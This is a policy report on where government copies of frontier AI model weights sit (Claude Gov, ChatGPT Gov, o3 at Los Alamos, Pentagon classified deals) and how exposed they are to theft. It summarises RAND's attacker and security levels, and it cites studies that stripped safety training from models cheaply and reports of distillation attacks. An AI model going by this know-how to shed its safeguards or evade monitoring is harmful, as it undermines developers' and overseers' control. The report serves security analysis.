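# Government-hosted copies of frontier AI models and the risk of weight theft

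## Model weights, weight theft and the two views of government hosting

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, keep them on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Some government agencies cannot use that service because their staff may not send classified documents to a commercial website, so AI companies and cloud providers bring the models to them. Anthropic offers Claude Gov and OpenAI offers ChatGPT Gov, cloud providers run models in regions reserved for classified work, and model files have been moved to US national laboratories.

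Some of these arrangements leave an extra copy of the model weights, the developer's most valuable file, on a system that a government runs or that a contractor runs only for government use. In this report, "government copy" means that extra copy, and "core weights" means the copies on the developer's own systems, which serve training, research and commercial customers. AI security researchers disagree about whether government copies make theft of the weights more or less likely. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of the detail is secret.

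### What a thief gets from the file

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In a frontier model they fill terabytes of storage, and they account for nearly all the difference between a strong model and a useless one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, concentrated on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in a model's development, including the data, the computing power and the researchers' improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model was far cheaper, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 11 trillion words of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays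 only to run the model. Apart from hardware, the thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights file itself.

Paying customers send requests to the developer's servers through an interface and don't receive the model's weights. The developer can log or refuse any request, close an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once. It has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's machine.

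The model's own refusals also don't last long once someone else has the weights. A commercial model declines dangerous requests largely because its developer gave it extra training to do so, and anyone with the weights can train it again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gathers the experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues managed something similar with roughly a hundred examples. Those models were small by present standards. Developers have since tried to build models that resist such tampering, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, still describe safeguards as much easier to remove once an attacker has the weights. Safeguards can also be removed without the weights, as Zhan and colleagues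 showed with a closed model by using the retraining service its developer sold to customers, but the developer could switch that service off.

An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the attacker puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies said that six China-based AI firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If distillation can copy so much, a state has somewhat less reason to risk stealing weights. But the distiller must still train its own model, learns only from the answers it collects, and works through a channel the developer can monitor. Stealing the weights gives the attacker the original model. It can also help them attack the developer's live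 service, since Bengio and colleagues note that people with full access to one model may find weaknesses that carry over to similar closed ones.

Weight theft is unusual among security failures because it has no remedy. A company can change a stolen password, but a developer can do nothing to a stolen copy of its weights, which works as well after the theft is discovered as before. The theft may often go undiscovered, because copying leaves the original in place. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone notices them.

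The evidence on whether model weights can be recalled comes mainly from models that developers released on purpose, since Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed weight theft as of December 2025. They report that websites can take a released model down, but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible. A government that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so they might spread much less. They would be no easier to recall, because nobody outside that government could check that it had deleted every copy.

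The advantage of stealing a model shrinks with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best models anyone can download, so a stolen frontier model could be no better than freely available ones a year later. But a year may be long enough for a thief who wants to use the model for cyberattacks.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people for the 2024 report, including government security specialists and senior security staff at AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Others involve bribery, a tampered supply chain, radio emissions from equipment, or an armed raid. The researchers included a vector if they found it in real use, if most of the experts who commented thought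 it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that are not public.

The categories work as separate routes to the same file. Excellent software security does nothing about a bribed administrator.

The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). They judged eight of the 38 vectors to be within reach of states but not of criminals or insiders. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions behind the table below; the examples in the last column are illustrations.

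| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist tries leaked passwords on thousands of companies at random |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker sends employees to a fake login page |
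| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A disgruntled researcher tries to copy the weights before resigning |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | An intelligence agency combines unpublished software flaws with a recruited employee |
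| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A major power tampers with servers before delivery and waits years to use them |

For government copies, the step from SL3 to SL4 matters most, because foreign intelligence services are the obvious thieves and SL4 is the first level meant to stop them. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few they give the highest priority.

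Each level adds to the requirements of the one before, and the higher levels are expensive. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and sharply limits who may access the weights. SL4 adds confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while in use, so that a machine's administrator cannot simply read it. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security around the weights.

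RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An "SL4" label is therefore an informed judgement rather than a precise measurement. The scale's budgets also date from 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, warns in a proposal that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If so, a million dollars will buy a more capable attack than it did in 2024.

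RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough to build an SL5 site for running finished models, provided the users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. The design still needs detailed engineering and a prototype.

The leading developers are some way below that level. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the same report placed both firms below SL3. On either account, the core weights lack reliable protection against a capable state, and any government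 copy should be judged against that baseline.

### Air gaps, Impact Levels and classified networks

Governments describe their systems as air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks and that data enters and leaves only by controlled transfer, such as on an inspected drive. This removes the easiest route for a remote thief. RAND still lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 attack vectors, because attackers have crossed such gaps before, often using portable devices. The size of the weights helps the defender, since terabytes are hard to smuggle out through a slow covert channel. They are easier to carry out on a disk, so the people who can enter the room become a greater concern.

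The US Defense Department grades cloud systems by Impact Level (IL), according to how sensitive the data on them may be. IL4 and IL5 are for unclassified but sensitive data, and IL6 is for data classified as Secret. Top Secret data falls outside this scale. A leak of Secret data could do "serious damage" to national security, while a leak of Top Secret data could do "exceptionally grave damage." The government keeps Secret and Top Secret data on separate networks, both apart from the public internet. Fewer people have access to Top Secret networks. They go through deeper background checks and can often use the networks only in specially built rooms.

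These government standards do not convert neatly into RAND's levels. An Impact Level reflects the sensitivity of the documents an agency puts into a system, not the value of the model running there. RAND's SL4 does include compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest federal baseline for unclassified cloud services, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence material, but each is only one requirement among many. A Top Secret network therefore meets one requirement of SL5 but may not meet the others.

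### Two opposed claims

One side holds that government work makes the weights safer, because a private company cannot hold off the most capable states by itself. It lacks the classified intelligence that governments have about attackers, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and it competes in a market that rewards speed. Government work brings security clearances for staff, inspectors who can withhold approval, and counterintelligence officers who know which foreign services are trying to get in. If these practices spread from the government contract to the rest of the company, the core weights gain protection that the developer would not have added on its own. RAND expected in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community, and the IFP proposal calls for a national sprint to get there. The two sources are not independent, since people who worked on the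 RAND report wrote the IFP proposal. Both support government help with security in general, which a developer might obtain without handing over a copy.

The other side argues that a thief needs only one copy, and each deployment that stores weights somewhere new adds a copy, a site, a set of administrators and a route by which the weights and their updates travel. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack vector and warns that they can undo otherwise comprehensive security, so RAND (2024) advised developers to centralise their copies on a few closely watched systems. On this view, government hosting does not guarantee security, because RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies.

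Both effects can occur in the same deployment, because the hardening claim is mostly about the developer's own systems and the extra-copy claim is about everywhere else. The dispute is over which effect is larger. Developers' current security, at around SL3, partly supports both sides. It leaves a great deal of room for improvement under government pressure. A well-defended government site may also add little risk of theft by a state that could already take the core weights, but a careless one could expose the weights to criminals or insiders whom the developer would have stopped.

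Added exposure is how much one more copy or site raises the chance that a model's weights are stolen from any location. Whether the hardening outweighs this exposure depends on where the weights are stored, who controls them there, how likely theft is at each site, and what the stolen version would be worth to the thief.

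## Where the weights sit in each kind of government deployment

A server must have a model's weights in its own memory to run the model. An agency can therefore either send its questions to machines that already hold the weights or have the weights copied to machines that are allowed to hold the questions. Only the second option adds a copy of the weights.

If staff on an air-gapped network can use a model, a copy of its weights must be inside that network, so outsiders can infer the existence of copies that no company has announced. They can't make the same inference about unclassified networks, which can usually reach a company's ordinary servers over an encrypted connection. On those networks, a product with a government name may not involve an extra copy.

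A busy model runs on many servers at once and each of them loads the weights, so one data centre may hold hundreds of duplicates. Because the duplicates share administrators, doors and software, a thief who can reach one can probably reach them all, and adding another in the same hall hardly changes the risk. A set of weights in a different building, under different administrators, gives the thief new people to bribe and new machines to break into. The relevant counts for theft are therefore sites (places with their own machines, administrators and physical access) and hosting parties (the organisations whose staff administer those machines). "New copy" below means weights on a system that did not hold them before, however many duplicates that system makes.

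### Five arrangements

Government use of frontier models takes five forms, though real products sometimes combine two of them.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | New copy of the weights? | New site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial service | The developer or its usual cloud provider | No | No |
| Government area of a commercial cloud | The cloud provider | Sometimes | Only if the area has its own data centres |
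| Classified cloud region | The cloud provider, with cleared staff | Yes | Yes |
| Government-owned machines on the premises | The agency, or a contractor working for it | Yes | Yes |
| Devices in the field | The unit that carries them | Yes, one per device | Yes, and the site moves |

An agency that uses the ordinary commercial service is treated like any other customer and can get very recent models. Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 for government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, which had FedRAMP authorisation by then. OpenAI manages that product itself, so the weights stay with OpenAI and its cloud suppliers.

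A government area is a part of a commercial cloud that the provider reserves for public-sector customers and unclassified work. Whether it adds another site that holds the weights depends on how the provider built it. Microsoft's Azure Government runs in data centres separate from those that serve other customers, so running a model there requires a copy of the weights there. Google has mostly met the same requirements with software controls and vetted staff inside its ordinary US data centres, so a model offered that way may run on machines that already held its weights.

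For a classified cloud region, the provider sets up data centres for one government's secret work, cuts them off from the internet and staffs them with cleared employees. The provider runs the machines, as it does in its commercial cloud, but the weights for the first and every later version of the model have to cross the air gap.

When the government owns the machines, the agency or a contractor that runs a facility for it holds the administrator passwords and controls physical access. Google has sold Gemini in roughly this form since 2025, on racks of its Distributed Cloud hardware that a customer can install in its own building and run with no outside connection. Google, a contractor or the customer can operate those racks, so the product's name alone doesn't identify the hosting party.

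Whether a model can run on a device in the field depends mostly on its size. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes when each weight is stored in two bytes. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a powerful laptop. A frontier model of one terabyte would need 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load. Those chips would fill a rack that could go on a ship or in a shipping container but would be too big for a person to carry. Small devices will therefore mostly hold small models, often ones whose weights anyone can already download. A rack that travels with a military unit would be more worrying, because an enemy could capture it whole. Field deployment is the least documented of the five arrangements, and OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon rules it out for OpenAI's models by confining them to the cloud.

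### ChatGPT Gov and GenAI.mil

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov for US agencies in January 2025. GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency With ChatGPT Gov* opened by describing a tool that lets agencies "host AI models on premises". Taken literally, this would mean that every department that signed up had a copy of OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) describes a more modest arrangement, in which an agency installs the product in its own account on Microsoft's commercial Azure or Azure Government cloud, "on top of" Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through that service, which receives text from a customer's software and sends text back. Felipe Millon, who led OpenAI's government sales, told reporters that customers get "container images" (packages of ready-to-run software) and host those themselves, as GovCIO Media also reported.

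OpenAI's announcement suggests that the package contains the chat application, with its user accounts, saved conversations and uploaded files, and that the application calls a model on Microsoft's machines. The announcement does not mention weights, so the conclusion that they stay with Microsoft is an inference. The inference is strong because an application that calls a model service does not need the model file.

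If ten agencies install ChatGPT Gov in Azure Government, each has its own copy of the application, store of conversations and group of administrators, but Microsoft can serve all ten from one installation of the model. A corrupt administrator at one agency could read colleagues' conversations but could not steal the weights of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI offered through the product at launch. The weights are more exposed because Microsoft runs the model in Azure Government, and each additional agency adds almost nothing to that exposure.

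Agencies wanted to host the application mainly to get it approved faster. ChatGPT Enterprise did not yet have FedRAMP authorisation, but agencies' security officers could approve the application inside an environment they already controlled. ChatGPT Enterprise has since been authorised, so agencies have less reason to host anything. In January 2025, OpenAI also said it was evaluating an extension of ChatGPT Gov to Azure's classified regions. That would have required weights inside those regions, though Microsoft would still have run the machines.

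The scale of GenAI.mil makes it easier to misjudge. The Pentagon launched the web portal in December 2025 to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT Mil and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). All three are approved for unclassified work up to IL5. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but it refused the contract terms Anthropic insisted on, which were against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

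The Pentagon counted over 1.3 million GenAI.mil users in the first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). These users type into a portal and read the answers, so they get no closer to the weights than commercial customers do. The risk of theft depends far more on where the vendors run the three models. The Pentagon's announcements give the security grade, IL5, but not the data centres. IL5 allows the use of a government area of a commercial cloud, so GenAI.mil may have put weights at a new site for each of the three models or at no new site at all.

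### Classified clouds and Claude Gov

Bloomberg reported in May 2024, well before most of the current products existed, that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft kept the model fixed, so it could read an agency's files but did not learn from them. This protected the agencies' secrets and limited what a thief could gain, because the weights never contained classified information.

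Claude Gov is a different model from the commercial Claude. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built a custom set of models for national security customers, and that only people working in classified environments could use them. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists better handling of intelligence documents and of certain languages among the changes, along with fewer refusals when users bring in classified material. (The Pentagon has since asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).) A copy of Claude Gov on a classified network is therefore a separate file with its own value to a thief.

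At least two copies of the Claude Gov weights probably exist. Anthropic put the models through the same safety testing as its other models, so it presumably had the weights on its own systems before it delivered them, and it may well have kept them there. If it did, a thief who broke into Anthropic's systems could steal the government version without breaking into a government network.

Anthropic did not name the party hosting Claude Gov. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models can run in Top Secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*), so if any agency uses them there, the weights are inside at least one such environment. Nextgov/FCW also noted that government customers could already get two older models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. DefenseScoop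 reported that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified work through Palantir, a defence software company. Amazon is therefore the most likely host for at least some of the copies, with Palantir supplying the software around the model, though this remains a guess for Claude Gov in particular.

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic was the first company on the "high side", meaning the classified networks. Whether that is right depends on how one counts GPT-4. OpenAI's weights for that model were on a classified network in 2024, but Microsoft had put them there and ran the machines.

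### The o3 weights at Los Alamos

The best-documented government copy is on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos is one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, along with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The government owns the laboratory, but a contractor, Triad National Security, manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. The people who administer Venado therefore work for neither OpenAI nor a cloud provider.

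Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the agreement on 30 January 2025 to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, move the machine to a classified network and share it with researchers from the other two laboratories. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft on the installation. It also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances.

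In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating published in April 2026 after visiting the laboratory, describes the delivery; the laboratory's press releases don't mention it. Carrying the weights on drives avoided sending them over a network, but it also meant that another copy existed outside both OpenAI's servers and Venado during the journey. It is not public whether the drives were wiped, destroyed or taken back to California.

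#### When Venado joined the classified network

Accounts differ on when the move happened, and the timing affects how well protected the weights were in their first weeks. Vox dates the move to August 2025, three months after the briefcases. The laboratory's statements suggest it began earlier.

Staff were already saying in July 2024 that Venado would eventually handle classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024). The first part of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published on 1 May 2025, described the machine's new role "as it moves to a classified network". In it, Mark Chadwick, an associate director, said the move "happened quickly" because of the pace of AI. The phrase "as it moves" appeared again in later parts of the series on 15 and 22 May, but the parts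 share an introduction, so the repetition is weak evidence that the move was still going on. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3.

Most likely, the agreement came in January, the move began by 1 May, the weights arrived during May, and the move ended sometime before 28 August. Moving a supercomputer to a classified network can take months of rewiring, inspection and approval, so the August date Vox gives may be when the work finished and weapons research began. It may also be just the date of the press release.

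Keating writes that researchers first used the system for a wide range of science, before it moved to the classified network. If o3 was on the system then, OpenAI's weights spent up to three months outside that network. They would still not have been on the open internet, since Keating describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system. But the unclassified side of a weapons laboratory is more exposed than its classified side. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that these research environments "are not hermetically sealed".

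#### One copy, three laboratories

Three laboratories share the one copy of the model on Venado. Scientists at Sandia, in nearby Albuquerque, and at Livermore, near San Francisco, can use the machine without having the weight file. Keating reports that users reach the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT. In this report's terms, the deployment added one new copy, one new site and one new hosting party. Sharing does add people and connections around that site, which gives an attacker some additional ways to try to reach the machine.

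Venado is at a guarded site, in a 44,000-square-foot room with five other supercomputers. The same complex contains a tape library of nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network, so the laboratory already has strong reasons to control who enters. It still let Keating in to see the cabinets in January 2026, although officials would not let him question the model.

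#### OpenAI's earlier practice

Two years earlier, by contrast, OpenAI (2023) stated that it offered its most powerful models as services and distributed their weights only to Microsoft. It made the statement in October 2023, ahead of an AI safety summit in Britain.

OpenAI's sentence about not distributing weights "for such models" refers to the most powerful models, which OpenAI was already selling access to. Some readers have taken it to cover only unreleased models, and press coverage may have contributed to the misreading. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI on protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and followed this immediately with the sentence about "such models", although the two sentences are in different sections of OpenAI's text.

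o3 was already on sale to the public when its weights went to Los Alamos, so the Venado deployment departs from OpenAI's 2023 statement only under the wider reading, which is the correct one. The air-gapped GPT-4 deployment of 2024 was consistent with the statement because Microsoft ran that cloud, whereas a laboratory contractor runs Venado. OpenAI broke no promise, because the statement described its practice at the time and did not commit it to continuing. But nineteen months after the statement, at least one more organisation held the weights of a leading OpenAI model.

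OpenAI's weights may go onto more government machines. Moving Venado to the classified network cut off a number of open research projects, and Keating gives this as a main reason for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026) describes both as Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines built around NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. OpenAI has also signed a memorandum with the Energy Department to explore further work. None of this shows that OpenAI's weights will go onto either machine, but that would be a natural next step.

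### Eight companies on the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to bring AI onto its classified networks from seven companies: AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. It added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover IL6, for Secret data, and "IL7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) describes as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

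The Pentagon turned to several suppliers after it fell out with Anthropic and declared the company a "supply chain risk". Of GenAI.mil's original partners, Anthropic was the only one whose models were in the Pentagon's classified work at the time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The decision had little to do with the security of weights. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but it also means that several developers, instead of one, will have weights on military classified networks.

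The eight agreements involve fewer than eight new sets of secret weights. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns the maker of Grok, have closed frontier models of their own to protect. Michael described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, and Oracle also has a large cloud business, so these three matter mainly as possible hosts for other companies' models. NVIDIA makes chips and publishes open models. Reflection's business is also open models, which there is no reason to steal because their weights are free to download.

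Open models can still involve secret weights in two cases. First, the weights are secret until release, so a government copy that arrives earlier needs the same protection as a copy of a closed model. Second, a customer can retrain an open model on private data. Axios reported in *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) that Reflection has agreed to supply the Energy Department with models the department can customise in this way for the Genesis Mission, its programme for AI in science. The customised weights would not be public, and some might carry traces of the private data.

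For the closed models, the number of copies depends on how the Pentagon pairs developers with hosts. In a hypothetical case, two cloud providers each offer the same developer's model on both the Secret and the Top Secret network. Because the networks are separate, each provider needs a copy of the weights on both, which makes four installations. If each installation has a backup at another location in case of a power failure, there are eight, and every new version of the model has to be sent to all of them. A press release saying that a company will deploy at IL6 and IL7 could therefore mean two sites or many more.

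It is also possible that no copies exist yet. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract while others were still finalising the details, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had full authorisation and got no reply when it asked. The agreements therefore show where weights may go, but the announcement of an agreement should not be taken as evidence that a copy exists.

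Anthropic's case is the least clear. The Pentagon ordered its personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems, and in late August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. If administrators deleted the Claude weights in between, the dispute reduced the number of government copies for a time. If they only switched off access, the weights stayed in place and a thief could still have taken them. Meanwhile, according to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model strong in cyber operations. If the NSA ran Mythos behind an air gap, that government copy would be among the most attractive targets for weight theft. If the agency instead used Anthropic's own servers for unclassified work, there was no extra copy.

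The table shows where the weights sat in early September 2026, as far as the companies and agencies had disclosed it by then. It marks each hosting party that is inferred.

| Product | Hosting party for the weights | Network | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise for agencies | OpenAI and its cloud suppliers | Unclassified, FedRAMP-authorised | Which data centres serve government users |
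| ChatGPT Gov | Microsoft (inferred); the agency hosts the application | Unclassified Azure, up to IL5 | Confirmation that no weights go to the agency |
| Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil | The vendors or their cloud providers (inferred) | Unclassified, IL5 | Data centres; whether any of the three needed a new copy |
| GPT-4 for intelligence agencies | Microsoft | Air-gapped classified cloud | Number of sites; which models replaced GPT-4 |
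| Claude Gov | Probably AWS for some copies (inferred) | Classified, including Top Secret | Number of copies; whether the 2026 removal order led to deletions |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Google, a contractor or the customer | The customer's own, air-gapped if it wishes | Which agencies run it, and who operates the racks |
| o3 on Venado | Los Alamos National Laboratory, under Triad | Classified; three laboratories share it | What happened to the drives; whether a newer model has replaced o3 |
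| Models under the May 2026 agreements | Varies by vendor | IL6 and "IL7" | Which are running, on whose machines and at how many sites |
| Mythos at the NSA (reported) | Unknown | Unknown | Whether the agency has the weights at all |

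## Who controls a copy once it is inside a government network

Cloud providers, laboratories and agencies run the machines that hold government copies. A developer's control over a copy depends on what the developer's staff can still do from outside and on what the host has promised. Four powers matter: seeing how people use the model, changing it, switching it off, and getting the weights back or having them destroyed. A developer has all four on its own commercial service, though it shares some with its cloud suppliers. It may have none on someone else's machines, or have a formal power that it can't exercise.

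Companies rarely publish their arrangements for controlling these copies. Claude Gov has the most complete public record because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court partly over whether the company could interfere with a copy that was already running.

### What the court found about Claude Gov

In early March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk". He relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". If Michael was right, Anthropic could change or switch off copies on defence networks.

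Judge Rita Lin found on 27 August that Anthropic had no power to control its model once it was inside a government network, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Two Anthropic executives had described the arrangement in declarations to the court, which the government offered nothing to rebut. They said Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, then only responds to feedback. It can't access, alter or shut down the model, or read users' prompts.

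Claude Gov comes with a monitoring program that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block requests. The commercial Claude, by contrast, has real-time safeguards that can sometimes intervene. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare was, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit" on the Pentagon, since the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

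Anthropic decides what a new version of Claude is like, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon decide whether to install it. Engineers can't patch a deployed Claude model as they would ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new version that replaces the old one completely. Before anyone uses the new version, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

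Because the host holds the weights, it could retrain the installed model itself, which Anthropic cannot do. Whether Anthropic's contracts permit this is not public. The cloud providers' role in testing also suggests that a company such as Amazon hosts at least some of the copies.

All of this comes from Anthropic's own executives, who had an interest in showing that the company could not interfere. Their account is still convincing, because the government had strong reasons to disprove it and far better access to the machines. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration dealt only with the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the "true concern" of the Department of War, the administration's name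 for the Defense Department. The Pentagon had audited its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it never claimed to have found any wrongdoing.

### Why Anthropic could not detect a theft

Lin used these facts to reject the charge that Anthropic might sabotage a running model. They also imply that Anthropic could not itself detect the theft of Claude Gov's weights from a defence network, a point that neither side had a reason to raise in court.

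To steal the weights, someone has to read a very large file and move it onto a drive or across a network. The host's logs would show signs of this, such as an administrator's account opening the file at an odd hour, an unregistered drive, or heavy traffic between two servers that rarely exchange data. Anthropic has no access to the deployed model, so it presumably has no access to those logs either.

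The risk scores would be little help against weight theft even if Anthropic could read them, because they rate prompts and a thief who copies the weights file doesn't send any. They might help against distillation, which relies on prompts.

Anthropic would learn of a theft only if the host or the Pentagon told it, or if the stolen model was found elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service that used the model quietly might never reveal the theft. Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance, so the Pentagon could brief some of the company's staff, but whether anyone is required to do so is not public. Counterintelligence officers might also prefer to delay telling Anthropic so they could watch the thief.

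A dispute over a military operation suggests that the developer also learns about ordinary use second-hand. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes an appeals court's later opinion at length, press reports in the case file identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Anthropic had no usage records of its own, so it had to ask to find out what Claude had done.

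The same isolation also gives the government copy some protection. If Anthropic could shut down Claude Gov remotely, a hacker who broke into Anthropic might be able to use that connection to reach a classified network. Security reviews put Anthropic at about SL3 or below, so the connection would be a serious weakness. Isolation protects the weights less if Anthropic also keeps them on its own systems, as it probably does.

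### What OpenAI kept under its agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. It accepted the Pentagon's demand that the military be allowed to use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that in return the company kept a presence around the model that Anthropic did not have.

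The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs the set of programs around them, which it calls a safety stack. These include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden. OpenAI also promised to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, which matches what Lin found about Claude Gov.

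OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. To do so, OpenAI's software or staff must see some information about what users ask the model, so OpenAI sees more than Anthropic does. How much more is unclear. The classifiers could run inside the classified cloud and report only to cleared OpenAI engineers working there, and nothing would then reach the company's headquarters. OpenAI's statement is consistent with those engineers being able to read every conversation or seeing only a count of flagged requests.

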